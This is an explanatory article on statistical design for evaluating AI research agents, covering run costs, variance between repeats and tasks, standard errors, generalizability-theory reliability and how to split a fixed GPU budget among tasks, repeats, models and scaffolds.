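# Dividing a limited budget of runs among tasks, repeats and models when evaluating AI research agents

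## What a run costs and how evaluations spend their runs

AI research agents are software systems built around a language model that do machine learning research with little or no human help. Given a problem and a computer, an agent writes code, trains models, reads the results and decides what to try next. Companies and outside evaluators test these agents partly for safety, since AI systems that can do AI research may speed up the development of more capable ones. For example, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) offered *MLE-bench*, a set of machine learning competitions, as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

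Evaluating AI research agents is expensive because one attempt at a task can occupy GPUs (the processors that train neural networks) for hours or days, whereas a language model can answer an exam question in seconds. Results also vary considerably between attempts, even with the same agent and task, so one attempt is weak evidence. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to trade off the number of tasks, the number of repeats per task and the number of models compared.

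### What happens in a run

A run is one complete attempt by one system at one task, ending in a score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a starting folder of code, a description of the goal and a grader that scores the result, usually with limits on time and model fees. In one of its tasks, the agent has 12 hours and $10 in fees to find a better way to split materials-science text into the units a language model reads.

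*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) divides the system under test into the model, which plans and chooses the next action, and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. When Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds, it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. If the scaffold changes along with the model, an evaluation therefore compares whole systems rather than models.

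In one logged run from Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, to train a small language model to write Python functions. It first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 sample problems. Its first training job, on about 203,000 examples, was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after more than five hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing configuration file and reached a score of 28.7%. A last round of training, started with 48 minutes left, raised the score to 37.3%. The run lasted 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees and roughly $23 to $28 in GPU rental. A single early misjudgement used up more than half of the time, and such mistakes are one reason two runs of the same system can end with very different scores.

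Grading comes last and uses resources of its own. The simplest arrangement is that of *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), where the evaluation software ends the run at its time limit, picks the best saved model and runs a locked scoring script. For tasks that use GPUs, *FrontierCS 2* (2026) sets one allowance of GPU-hours for the agent's experiments and another for scoring. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), where agents try to replicate published papers, re-executes each submission on a fresh machine and then uses a language model to mark it against a detailed rubric.

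### Repeats, variance and standard error

A repeat is another run of the same system on the same task under the same conditions. Papers also call repeats seeds, rollouts or rounds. They usually count the first run as a repeat, so "three repeats" usually means three runs in total.

If a system attempts a task three times and scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, its mean score is 0.5. The variance measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of scores, which here is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.04. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.2. The standard error is the typical distance between the mean of a given number of runs and the system's true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.2 / √3, or about 0.12. Halving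 the standard error would take four times as many runs.

Published results follow this rule only roughly. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in its best scaffold 36 times per competition and reported a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, from which the rule predicts about 1.7 points for three runs. They reported standard errors of 1.0 and 2.0 points on two altered hardware set-ups with three runs each. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard error precisely. Results can also vary widely between runs of a single task. On a continual-learning problem, Garikaparthi and colleagues recorded a mean accuracy of about 31% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points and a best run of 80%.

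Run variance is the spread between repeats, and task variance is how much one system's true average score differs from task to task. When an evaluator compares two models, the task-by-model variance also matters. It is how much the true difference between the models changes from task to task. If model A truly averages 0.6 on one task and 0.4 on another, and model B averages 0.5 on both, then A leads by 0.1 on the first task and trails by 0.1 on the second. The variance of those two differences is 0.02, and running more repeats on the two tasks would not reduce it.

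### The price of one pass

A pass is one run by one system on every task in a benchmark. GPU-hours are the most stable measure of the resources a pass uses, because time limits stay fixed while prices change. The figures below are based on every run using its full time limit and exclude any GPU time for grading.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Limit per run | GPU-hours per pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
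| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours, one A10 | 1,800 | Chan and colleagues |
| PostTrainBench | 28 | 10 hours, one H100 | 280 | Rank and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 20 | 12 hours, one A10 | 240 | Starace and colleagues |
| ResearchGym | 5 | 12 hours, one A100 | 60 | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| 1GC-7RC | 7 | 40–120 minutes, one A100 | 7 | Kampa and colleagues |

RE-Bench is a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), each task allows 8 hours on one to six H100s, so one pass through all seven would use between 56 and 336 GPU-hours, or $140 to $840 in rental. The same article gives 360 GPU-hours for ResearchGym, but that figure covers three repeats and assumes 24-hour runs. ResearchGym's main experiment limited runs to 12 hours, so its three passes needed at most 180 GPU-hours.

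The older dollar figures are out of date. For MLE-bench, Hugging Face put the cost of a pass at about $5,500, of which $2,700 was GPU rental and most of the rest was fees for o1-preview, a 2024 model. Starace and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one 12-hour PaperBench run with OpenAI's o1 cost $400 in fees, or $8,000 for the 20 papers, plus $66 a paper for grading. A year later, agents were much cheaper to run and grading was somewhat cheaper. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report average costs of $4.90 to $54.90 per paper for the systems they ran, and about $832 for grading a full pass. Grading their cheapest system cost more than eight times as much as running it, and they say grading costs limit repeated evaluation.

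In the more recent PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues put GPU rental at up to about $840 a pass and model fees at from under $35 to about $910. They list the fees "per run", but the logged run above cost $4.62 and the listed fee for the same system is about $420, so the listed fees evidently cover all 28 tasks.

Rental prices also vary. Rank and colleagues assumed $2.50 to $3 per H100-hour. *Athanor* (2026), an account of a four-day research campaign by AI agents, used $3.49, the median across 41 cloud providers for the relevant class of GPU. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) used $6.88 per H100-hour. Across this range, the rental cost of a PostTrainBench pass rises from $700 to more than $1,900. The prices come from different sellers and possibly reflect different terms, so they do not establish a trend.

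Whether GPUs or model fees make up most of a run's cost depends on the task. In one run that Pakhomov and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 compared nine training algorithms on four simulated GPUs for 19 hours. The tokens cost about $2, and the GPU time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices. In the *Athanor* campaign, the agents' own inference made up 9% of the $11,800 total. In PaperBench in 2025, model fees were the larger part, at $400 against perhaps $18 for GPU rental. Budgeting in GPU-days therefore works well for tasks with heavy experiments but poorly for tasks that are mostly reading and coding.

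Runs also differ in cost. Reserved GPUs cost as much idle as busy, and Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents left them idle 26% of the time. Three runs of one model on one of their tasks reserved between 6.9 and 14.7 GPU-hours for the same training work. Some agents also stop long before the time limit, as Chan and colleagues saw with two of their three scaffolds. The limit is therefore best treated as an upper bound, and actual costs are worth measuring early.

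### How published evaluations divided their runs

Most published evaluations use a full grid, in which every system attempts every task equally often, usually three times. Chan and colleagues made three runs per task their default, although they gave one system 16 and another 36. Chen and colleagues also used three, on a smaller version of MLE-bench, and said they were following convention. Running one system three times on every task in the full MLE-bench takes 5,400 GPU-hours, or 225 GPU-days.

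Kampa and colleagues could run each of seven systems five times on each of seven tasks because their tasks are short. All 245 runs together needed at most 245 GPU-hours, about a seventh of a single MLE-bench pass. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) made 324 runs, each of which could last a few days on one GPU. All six of their systems used the same model, so the runs compared scaffolds rather than models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) has the largest grid of this group, with 756 runs of 2 to 12 hours. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) has one of the smallest, with 72 runs of up to 24 hours. Each system attempted each task once with access to reference papers and once without, so the two runs tested different conditions instead of serving as repeats.

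| Source | Tasks | Systems | Runs per system and task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 36 | 7 | 3 | 756 |
| Starace and colleagues | 20 | 6 | 3 | 360 |
| Zou and colleagues | 18 | 6 | 3 | 324 |
| Kampa and colleagues | 7 | 7 | 5 | 245 |
| *When AI Designs AI* | 6 | 6 | 1 in each of 2 conditions | 72 |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues, main agent | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

Other evaluators ran some systems fewer times than others when money ran short. Rank and colleagues ran leading models in their makers' own scaffolds three times per task and most other systems once, so there is no measure of run variance for the systems run once. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks in which agents try to speed up scientific programs on ordinary processors, with eight hours per run. On its first version, eight systems ran three times per task and four ran once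 "because of cost".

For the second version, Liu and colleagues favoured breadth, running sixteen systems once per task. They ran two of those systems twice more to measure how much a total score varies between repeats. The standard deviation was 2.5 points for one and 4.4 for the other, while scores across the systems ranged from 25.5 to 67.4. Below the top two systems, no adjacent systems in the ranking were far enough apart to distinguish, even before accounting for this run-to-run variation. The design saves runs, but it relies on two systems to represent the variation of the other fourteen, and the difference between 2.5 and 4.4 is a reason for caution about that.

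In the first version, averaging over many tasks also made the total score more stable. One system's result on one task varied by an average of 7 to 13 points between repeats, while its mean over all 32 tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel.

### The running case

The running case is an invented example. An evaluator has 360 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one GPU for 24 hours. Each run takes 2 GPU-days, so the budget covers 180 runs. At the H100 prices above, renting the GPUs would cost about $22,000 to $59,000, before model fees. A run of this size is large but realistic, since the upper limit in RE-Bench, six GPUs for eight hours, is also 2 GPU-days.

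The evaluator has 30 tasks available, each scored from 0 to 1. The run variance is 0.04, as in the three scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the task-by-model variance is 0.02, as in the example of models A and B.

The number of tasks times the runs per task times the number of models cannot exceed 180. The customary design of three runs on all 30 tasks uses 90 runs per model, so it allows a comparison of only two models. To compare six, the evaluator could run each model once on every task, but would then have no repeats to measure run variance. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep three runs per task and use only ten tasks. If the answer is clear before the 180th run, the evaluator can stop and use the remaining GPU-days for something else.

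## Deciding what the result must support before dividing the runs

The same scores can support one claim well and another poorly, because the claim determines which differences between scores count as error. Suppose the evaluator in the running case runs two models three times on each of the 30 tasks, and model A averages 0.07 more than model B. Whether that lead is large enough depends on whether the conclusion is about only these 30 tasks or machine learning research more broadly, and whether it is about the models themselves or the models in one particular scaffold. Different claims call for different kinds of extra run, so the evaluator should choose the claim before dividing the budget.

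### These tasks or tasks like them

A fixed-set claim is about only the tasks in the benchmark, and a wider claim is about the larger population of tasks that the benchmark represents. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the larger population "generalized accuracy".

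For a fixed-set claim, run variance is the only source of error. With enough repeats, a system's average would settle on its true value for those tasks. For a wider claim, the choice of tasks adds error, since a different set of 30 tasks would have given a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from an unseen population and splits the variance of a mean score into two parts:

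variance of the mean = (task variance + run variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

Extra runs of either kind reduce the part that comes from run variance. Only new tasks reduce the part that comes from task variance.

The formula also works for one model's lead over another, except that task-by-model variance replaces task variance and run variance counts twice, once for each model. In the running case, the run part is 2 × 0.04 / 90, or about 0.0009, so the standard error for a fixed-set claim is 0.030 and the 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) is 0.058. A lead of 0.07 is enough to conclude that model A is better on these tasks. For a wider claim, the evaluator adds 0.02 / 30, or about 0.0007, which raises the standard error to 0.039 and the margin to 0.077. The same lead is then no longer enough. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues, notes the same possibility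 for real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A common mistake is to compute the standard error from the spread of scores across tasks and then use it for a claim about a fixed set of tasks. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The opposite mistake, using only the spread between repeats to support a wider claim, makes the interval too narrow. When runs are expensive, an evaluator making the wider claim can run each task once and still compute a valid standard error, because the spread across tasks already includes the noise from individual runs. A claim about a fixed set requires at least some repeats, because without them the evaluator cannot tell run variance from real differences between tasks.

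Wider claims also require that the tasks resemble independent draws from the population of interest, and tasks that share material do not. Miller found that standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage were about three times as large once he accounted for the grouping. Similarly, 30 research tasks built on the same dataset or codebase could provide less information than 30 independent ones.

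### A score or a comparison

Some decisions depend on an absolute score, such as whether a system has passed a level set in a company's safety framework, while others depend only on which of two systems is better. If both systems attempt the same tasks, the effects of task difficulty that they share cancel out of the comparison. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each task instead of comparing two separate averages. In his example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, this reduces the variance by a third without extra runs.

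An absolute score has no such protection. Suppose a model's true averages in the running example are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, which gives a task variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The table shows the standard errors for 30 tasks with three runs each.

| Claim | What remains in the error | Standard error | Extra runs that reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score on these tasks | Run variance | 0.021 | Repeats on every task |
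| Model A's score on tasks like these | Task variance and run variance | 0.057 | Mostly new tasks |
| A's lead over B on these tasks | Run variance of both models | 0.030 | Repeats on every task |
| A's lead over B on tasks like these | Task-by-model variance and run variance of both models | 0.039 | New tasks and, up to a point, repeats |

For a wider claim, A's lead over B is easier to measure than either model's score, but only because both models attempt the same tasks. If each model had a separate random set of 30 tasks, the standard error of the lead would be 0.080. An evaluator who needs to know whether a system exceeds a threshold will therefore probably need more tasks than one who only wants to rank two systems on the same tasks.

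### A model or a whole system

If the claim is about a complete system, such as a coding agent a company plans to deploy, the scaffold is part of what the evaluator measures. For a claim about the underlying model, the choice of scaffold is a source of error that only runs in other scaffolds can reduce.

The effect can be large, as with GPT-4o's medal rates on MLE-bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar check on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Three models each attempted the same 15 tasks once in each of four scaffolds, and changing the scaffold moved one model's average by as much as 0.267. With a single run per task, some of that movement is probably run variance. One scaffold was the worst for all three models, which would not have affected their order. Another tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.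 The second kind of effect is the one that matters for rankings, because it changes how far apart the models appear.

A small average effect of scaffolds is weak evidence that a ranking of models would stay the same under a different scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four sets of safety questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but some effects on individual models were large and in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

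Other conditions can matter in the same way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent one GPU and 5 to 20 minutes to find and operate a specialist scientific model. The study varied the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings, and ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. In these 8,640 runs, the information in the prompt affected scores more than the choice among three sizes of Qwen model. More time raised the completion rate for all three sizes. It also raised the largest model's average score but lowered the average score of the two smaller models' completed runs, so the measured gap between models depended on the time limit. The runs were short and only one task required training a model, but the tasks are otherwise fairly close to machine learning research.

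An evaluator who can test only one scaffold can reasonably either limit the claim to the systems tested or treat the scaffold as a sample from a population of scaffolds and include the variation between scaffolds in the error. However, that variation can't be estimated from a single scaffold. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats factors that an evaluator chooses deliberately as fixed, and factors that stand for a larger population, including agent scaffolds, as random.

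### An average or a rare success

For some safety questions, whether a system can succeed at all matters more than its average. A system that completes a dangerous research task in one run out of 20 has the capability, despite its low average. One verified success is enough to show this, and the main error is missing the capability by making too few attempts.

If a system succeeds with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 5%, three runs give a 14% chance of seeing a success, and it takes about 60 runs to reach 95%. If the evaluator in the running case spent all 180 runs on one model, each task would get six runs, and the chance of seeing a success on a given task would be 26% at the same success rate. Repeats on the few tasks that matter most are therefore more useful for this claim than broad coverage. Trying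 several scaffolds also helps, since a success with any of them counts. The reporting stage deals with what an evaluator may conclude if no run succeeds.

Inconsistent behaviour of this kind is common. On an RNA-folding task, Wiedmann and colleagues found that 72% of configurations submitted an answer in some of their five runs but not in others, and only 7% never did. Submitting an answer is easier than solving the task, but a single run could have been misleading for most of these configurations. Grading errors also matter more here than for an average, because one wrongly accepted run is enough to create a false claim. An apparent success is therefore worth checking by hand.

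### Projecting the reliability of a design

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how well a measurement would hold up under other conditions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and it is now standard in educational testing, where examiners are a source of error in students' scores.

The evaluator first decides what to measure, such as the underlying model, and which conditions the result should generalize over, such as tasks and scaffolds. The evaluator then uses existing scores to estimate how much variation comes from each source, including combinations of sources, such as a model's particular advantage on certain tasks. In the next step, called a decision study, the evaluator projects the error of a design that nobody has run yet by dividing each variance by the number of tasks, scaffolds or repeats the new design would average over.

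Messing used this method to compare 360 possible designs for a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether answers are safe. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. The same arithmetic applies to runs that take GPU-days, but an evaluator would have to estimate new variances for them.

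For ranking models on one benchmark, the method gives this ratio:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

Here t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds, and every model attempts every task once in every scaffold. M is the variance of the models' true averages. T measures how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, and S how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. E is the residual, which includes run variance. Reliability lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the true averages. Task difficulty and general scaffold quality do not appear in the formula because they shift all models equally and leave their order unchanged.

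Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × s) towards zero but leaves S/s unchanged, so it cannot raise reliability above M / (M + S/s). Repeats do not raise this limit either, because they reduce only the residual.

In the running case, suppose six models each attempt all 30 tasks once in a single scaffold, which uses all 180 runs. The task-by-model variance of 0.02 describes a difference between two models, so T is half of that, 0.01. E is the run variance of 0.04. The values of M and S are invented for this example. M is 0.01, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and S is 0.005.

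| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 scaffold | 5 | 0.40 |
| 30 tasks, 1 scaffold | 30 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 15 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 30 | 0.69 |

With the same 30 runs per model, using two scaffolds on 15 tasks would rank the models more reliably than using one scaffold on any number of tasks. If the evaluator wanted to rank only the six systems in that one scaffold, S would no longer count as error, and it would be better to keep all 30 tasks.

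Reliability also depends on which models are evaluated. When they are close in ability, M is small and the ratio falls, even if the measurements are just as precise. For a comparison of two particular models, a more direct figure is the smallest lead that a 95% interval can separate from zero. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives this as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance is everything in the ratio's denominator except M. With 30 tasks and one scaffold, this lead is 0.23 for a claim about models and 0.11 for a claim about systems.

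Anand found a similar ceiling for benchmarks graded by a language model. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 questions with one judge or 30 with two. With one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach 0.80. The ceiling depended on the grading method, and it rose to 0.986 when the judge chose between two answers instead of scoring each one. PaperBench also uses a language model as its grader, so a wider claim based on its scores may need a second grader as well as more papers.

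### How reliable agent leaderboards are

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results from Princeton University. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. Every result is a pass or a fail.

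Because the results are binary, the study modelled the log-odds of success, a scale on which separate effects add up. In its statistical model, a run's log-odds are the sum of an overall level and random effects for the task, the AI model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The study fitted this to each benchmark separately, then fitted a joint model to all nine, with further terms for differences between benchmarks. It used Bayesian estimation, which carries the uncertainty about each variance through to the reliability estimates.

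The results differed greatly between systems and models. The table's last column shows the ceiling for models with unlimited tasks and the same number of scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
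| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking their underlying models. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability for models would rise by at most about 0.10. Reliability for models was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks that test agents on live websites, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, which has only 45 tasks. CORE-Bench Hard is one of the closest of the nine to machine learning research because its agents reproduce results from published papers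 using the original code.

In the high figures for systems, differences between scaffolds count as real differences between systems. A large gap between a good scaffold and a poor one makes systems easier to rank, so these figures do not show that an evaluator could distinguish two similar models in the same scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree. This agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

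They then considered a wider claim, about how models rank across many kinds of agent task. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This helps because some models do particularly well on some benchmarks, and adding tasks from the same benchmark does not average this out. In the joint model, the variances specific to a benchmark total about 0.57, compared with 0.61 for lasting differences between models. Averaging over nine benchmarks reduces the benchmark-specific total to about 0.06.

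The same projections suggest that a balanced design would achieve comparable reliability for about $19,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs. With about 14 tasks per benchmark, the cost would fall to $8,144, a saving of up to 83%, but the target reliability for that design is about 0.71 rather than 0.75. In a check using repeated random subsets of 15 tasks per benchmark, the subset rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the top model was the same only 83% of the time. A small design may therefore be good enough for a general ranking but too unreliable for identifying the best model.

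There is some evidence that the adjusted rankings carry over to other tests. Their average rank correlation with four outside benchmarks was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for rankings by simple average score. However, three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues' dataset has very few repeats, so they could not separate run variance from the rest of the residual, and their results cannot show how many repeats to run. The estimates of scaffold effects also rest on little data, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Reliability on the log-odds scale can differ from the reliability of the percentages that leaderboards report. It tends to be higher where most scores are very low, as on SciCode, where every model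 scored below 10%. For absolute scores, reliability was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

Most of the tasks also involve no model training. The benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks, while benchmarks for research agents, such as ResearchGym and 1GC-7RC, are often much smaller. Adding tasks to one of these smaller benchmarks would probably help more than it did here, as in the invented example above, where going from 5 to 30 tasks raised reliability from 0.40 to 0.60. Spreading tasks over several benchmarks may also save less than projected, because the projections leave out the work of setting up each new benchmark, which for research tasks can mean separate software, data and grading.

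## Choosing between more tasks and more repeats

For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks reduces the error of a claim about tasks beyond those tested more than repeating existing tasks does. How much more depends on how the variance between runs of the same task compares with the variance between tasks, and the advantage may not hold when new tasks take a lot of time or money to prepare. If the claim covers only the tested tasks, its error depends only on the total number of runs.

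### The variance of a mean score

The formula that Miller uses for the variance of a mean score comes from averaging in two steps. Averaging R runs of one task divides the run variance by R but leaves the task's true average unchanged. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks then divides everything by N:

variance of the mean = (task variance + run variance / R) / N

Multiplying this out gives task variance / N + run variance / (N × R). Since N × R is the total number of runs, the run part is the same however a fixed total is divided. The evaluator can then reduce only the task part, by using more tasks.

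The run part roughly matches the results of Liu and colleagues on the 32 tasks of Accelerate Bench. If we divide the variation they found on single tasks by √32, the mean over all tasks should vary by about 1.2 to 2.3 points between repeats. The measured values ranged more widely, from 0.6 to 3.9 points, which is unsurprising with only three passes. This variation rarely changed the order of the eight systems, and the same ones came first, second and last in every pass.

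In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to a budget of 400 runs. They calculated that 100 tasks with four runs each would give a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, assuming that the task variance is five times the run variance. They also ran most of their systems 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require tools, and on FRAMES, where answers combine facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation, which is the task variance divided by the sum of the task and run variances, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so the task variance was only 0.4 to 3.4 times the run variance. At those ratios, the standard error would still be 61% to 67% lower with 100 tasks than with 10.

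The intraclass correlation is not enough to plan a design, because it is only a ratio. On the hardest GAIA questions it rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, but their figures imply that the run variance also rose, from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, which left little room for variation between tasks or between runs.

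### Two models on the same tasks

A model's true average score on a task can be split into the model's general level, the task's difficulty, and how much better or worse the model does on that task than expected from the first two. Subtracting one model's average from another's on the same task removes the task's difficulty. The difference between the models then varies from task to task only because of the third part, and this variation produces the task-by-model variance.

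Luck in individual runs does not cancel in this way. The two models' runs are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the lead = (task-by-model variance + 2 × run variance / R) / N

If the two models have different run variances, the evaluator adds the variances instead of doubling one. Miller gives a more general formula that also allows a different number of repeats for each model. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) applies that formula to models that play games, with shared opponents in place of shared tasks.

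When two models are compared, task difficulty cancels completely only if it shifts both models' scores equally. If a task is so hard that both models score zero, the model that leads on other tasks has no lead on that one. Very hard and very easy tasks can therefore add to the task-by-model variance even when neither model has a special skill at them.

In the running case, two models share 180 runs, so each has 90. The table shows three ways to divide them.

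| Tasks × repeats | Standard error, wider claim | Standard error, only the tasks used | Standard error, all 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 15 × 6 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 10 × 9 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.047 |

The first row is the design from the previous section. All three designs give every model 90 runs, so they have the same standard error for a claim about only the tasks used. However, the designs with fewer tasks support claims about fewer tasks. If the evaluator runs a random 15 of the 30 tasks and then makes a claim about all 30, the unused tasks add error, as the last column shows.

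Extra repeats are a poor substitute for more tasks here. With 15 tasks, it would take 24 repeats of each, or 360 runs per model, to match the standard error of 0.039 that 30 tasks give with 90 runs. With ten tasks, no number of repeats would be enough, because variation between tasks alone gives a standard error of 0.045.

A design with few tasks also gives a less reliable estimate of the standard error. For a wider claim, the evaluator usually estimates the standard error from the spread of the leads across tasks. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.05 for 30 tasks and 2.26 for ten, instead of the usual 1.96. With these multipliers, the expected margin is about 0.08 for the 30-task design and 0.12 for the ten-task one.

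### When each new task has a set-up cost

The comparison so far leaves out the work of creating tasks. For each new research task, someone has to prepare the data and software, write the grader and check that a good solution scores well. If this work comes out of the same budget as the runs, repeats become more attractive because they reuse an existing task.

Let S be the cost of setting up one task and C the cost of one repeat. N tasks with R repeats each cost N × (S + C × R), so a fixed budget allows fewer tasks as R rises. Replacing N in the variance formula by the number of tasks the budget allows shows that the variance is proportional to:

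(between-task variance + within-task variance / R) × (S + C × R)

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on R. The term between-task variance × C × R grows with R, because spending on repeats leaves less for tasks. The term within-task variance × S / R shrinks, because more repeats average out more of the luck. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best number of repeats:

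R* = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (set-up cost / cost of one repeat)]

The best number of repeats per task does not depend on the size of the budget, so a larger budget should go to more tasks with the same number of repeats. For one system's score, the within-task variance is the run variance and the between-task variance is the task variance. For a comparison of two models, the within-task variance is twice the run variance, the between-task variance is the task-by-model variance, and one repeat means one run by each model.

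Suppose the 30 tasks in the running case did not exist yet and each cost the equivalent of 16 GPU-days to set up. At the rental prices given earlier, that is about $960 to $2,640, enough for a few days of an engineer's time at most. The within-task variance is 0.08 and the between-task variance is 0.02, a ratio of 4. A repeat uses 4 GPU-days because both models run, so the ratio of setup cost to repeat cost is also 4. R* is therefore √(4 × 4) = 4.

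The next table shows what the 360 GPU-days would achieve with other numbers of repeats, allowing fractions of a task.

| Repeats per model | Tasks within budget | Standard error, wider claim | Increase over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.075 | 25% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.063 | 6% |
| 3 | 12.9 | 0.060 | 1% |
| 4 | 11.3 | 0.060 | – |
| 5 | 10 | 0.060 | 1% |
| 6 | 9 | 0.061 | 2% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.063 | 6% |
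| 16 | 4.5 | 0.075 | 25% |

Any number of repeats from three to six is within about 2% of the best result. Since the evaluator needs a whole number of tasks, ten tasks with five repeats is a practical choice that uses the budget exactly. Because the curve is flat, a rough estimate of the GPU-days needed for set-up is good enough. If set-up actually took 4 or 64 GPU-days instead of 16, the best number of repeats, R*, would be 2 or 8, but using four would raise the standard error by only about 5%. Using a single run per task would be a more serious mistake in this example.

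R* also depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models or estimate one model's score. For a single score, the between-task variance would be about 0.083, as in the earlier example of true averages spread evenly between 0 and 1. The within-task variance would be 0.04 and a repeat would take 2 GPU-days, so R* would be about 2. Covering more tasks becomes more important because differences in task difficulty no longer cancel.

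### When the supply of tasks runs out

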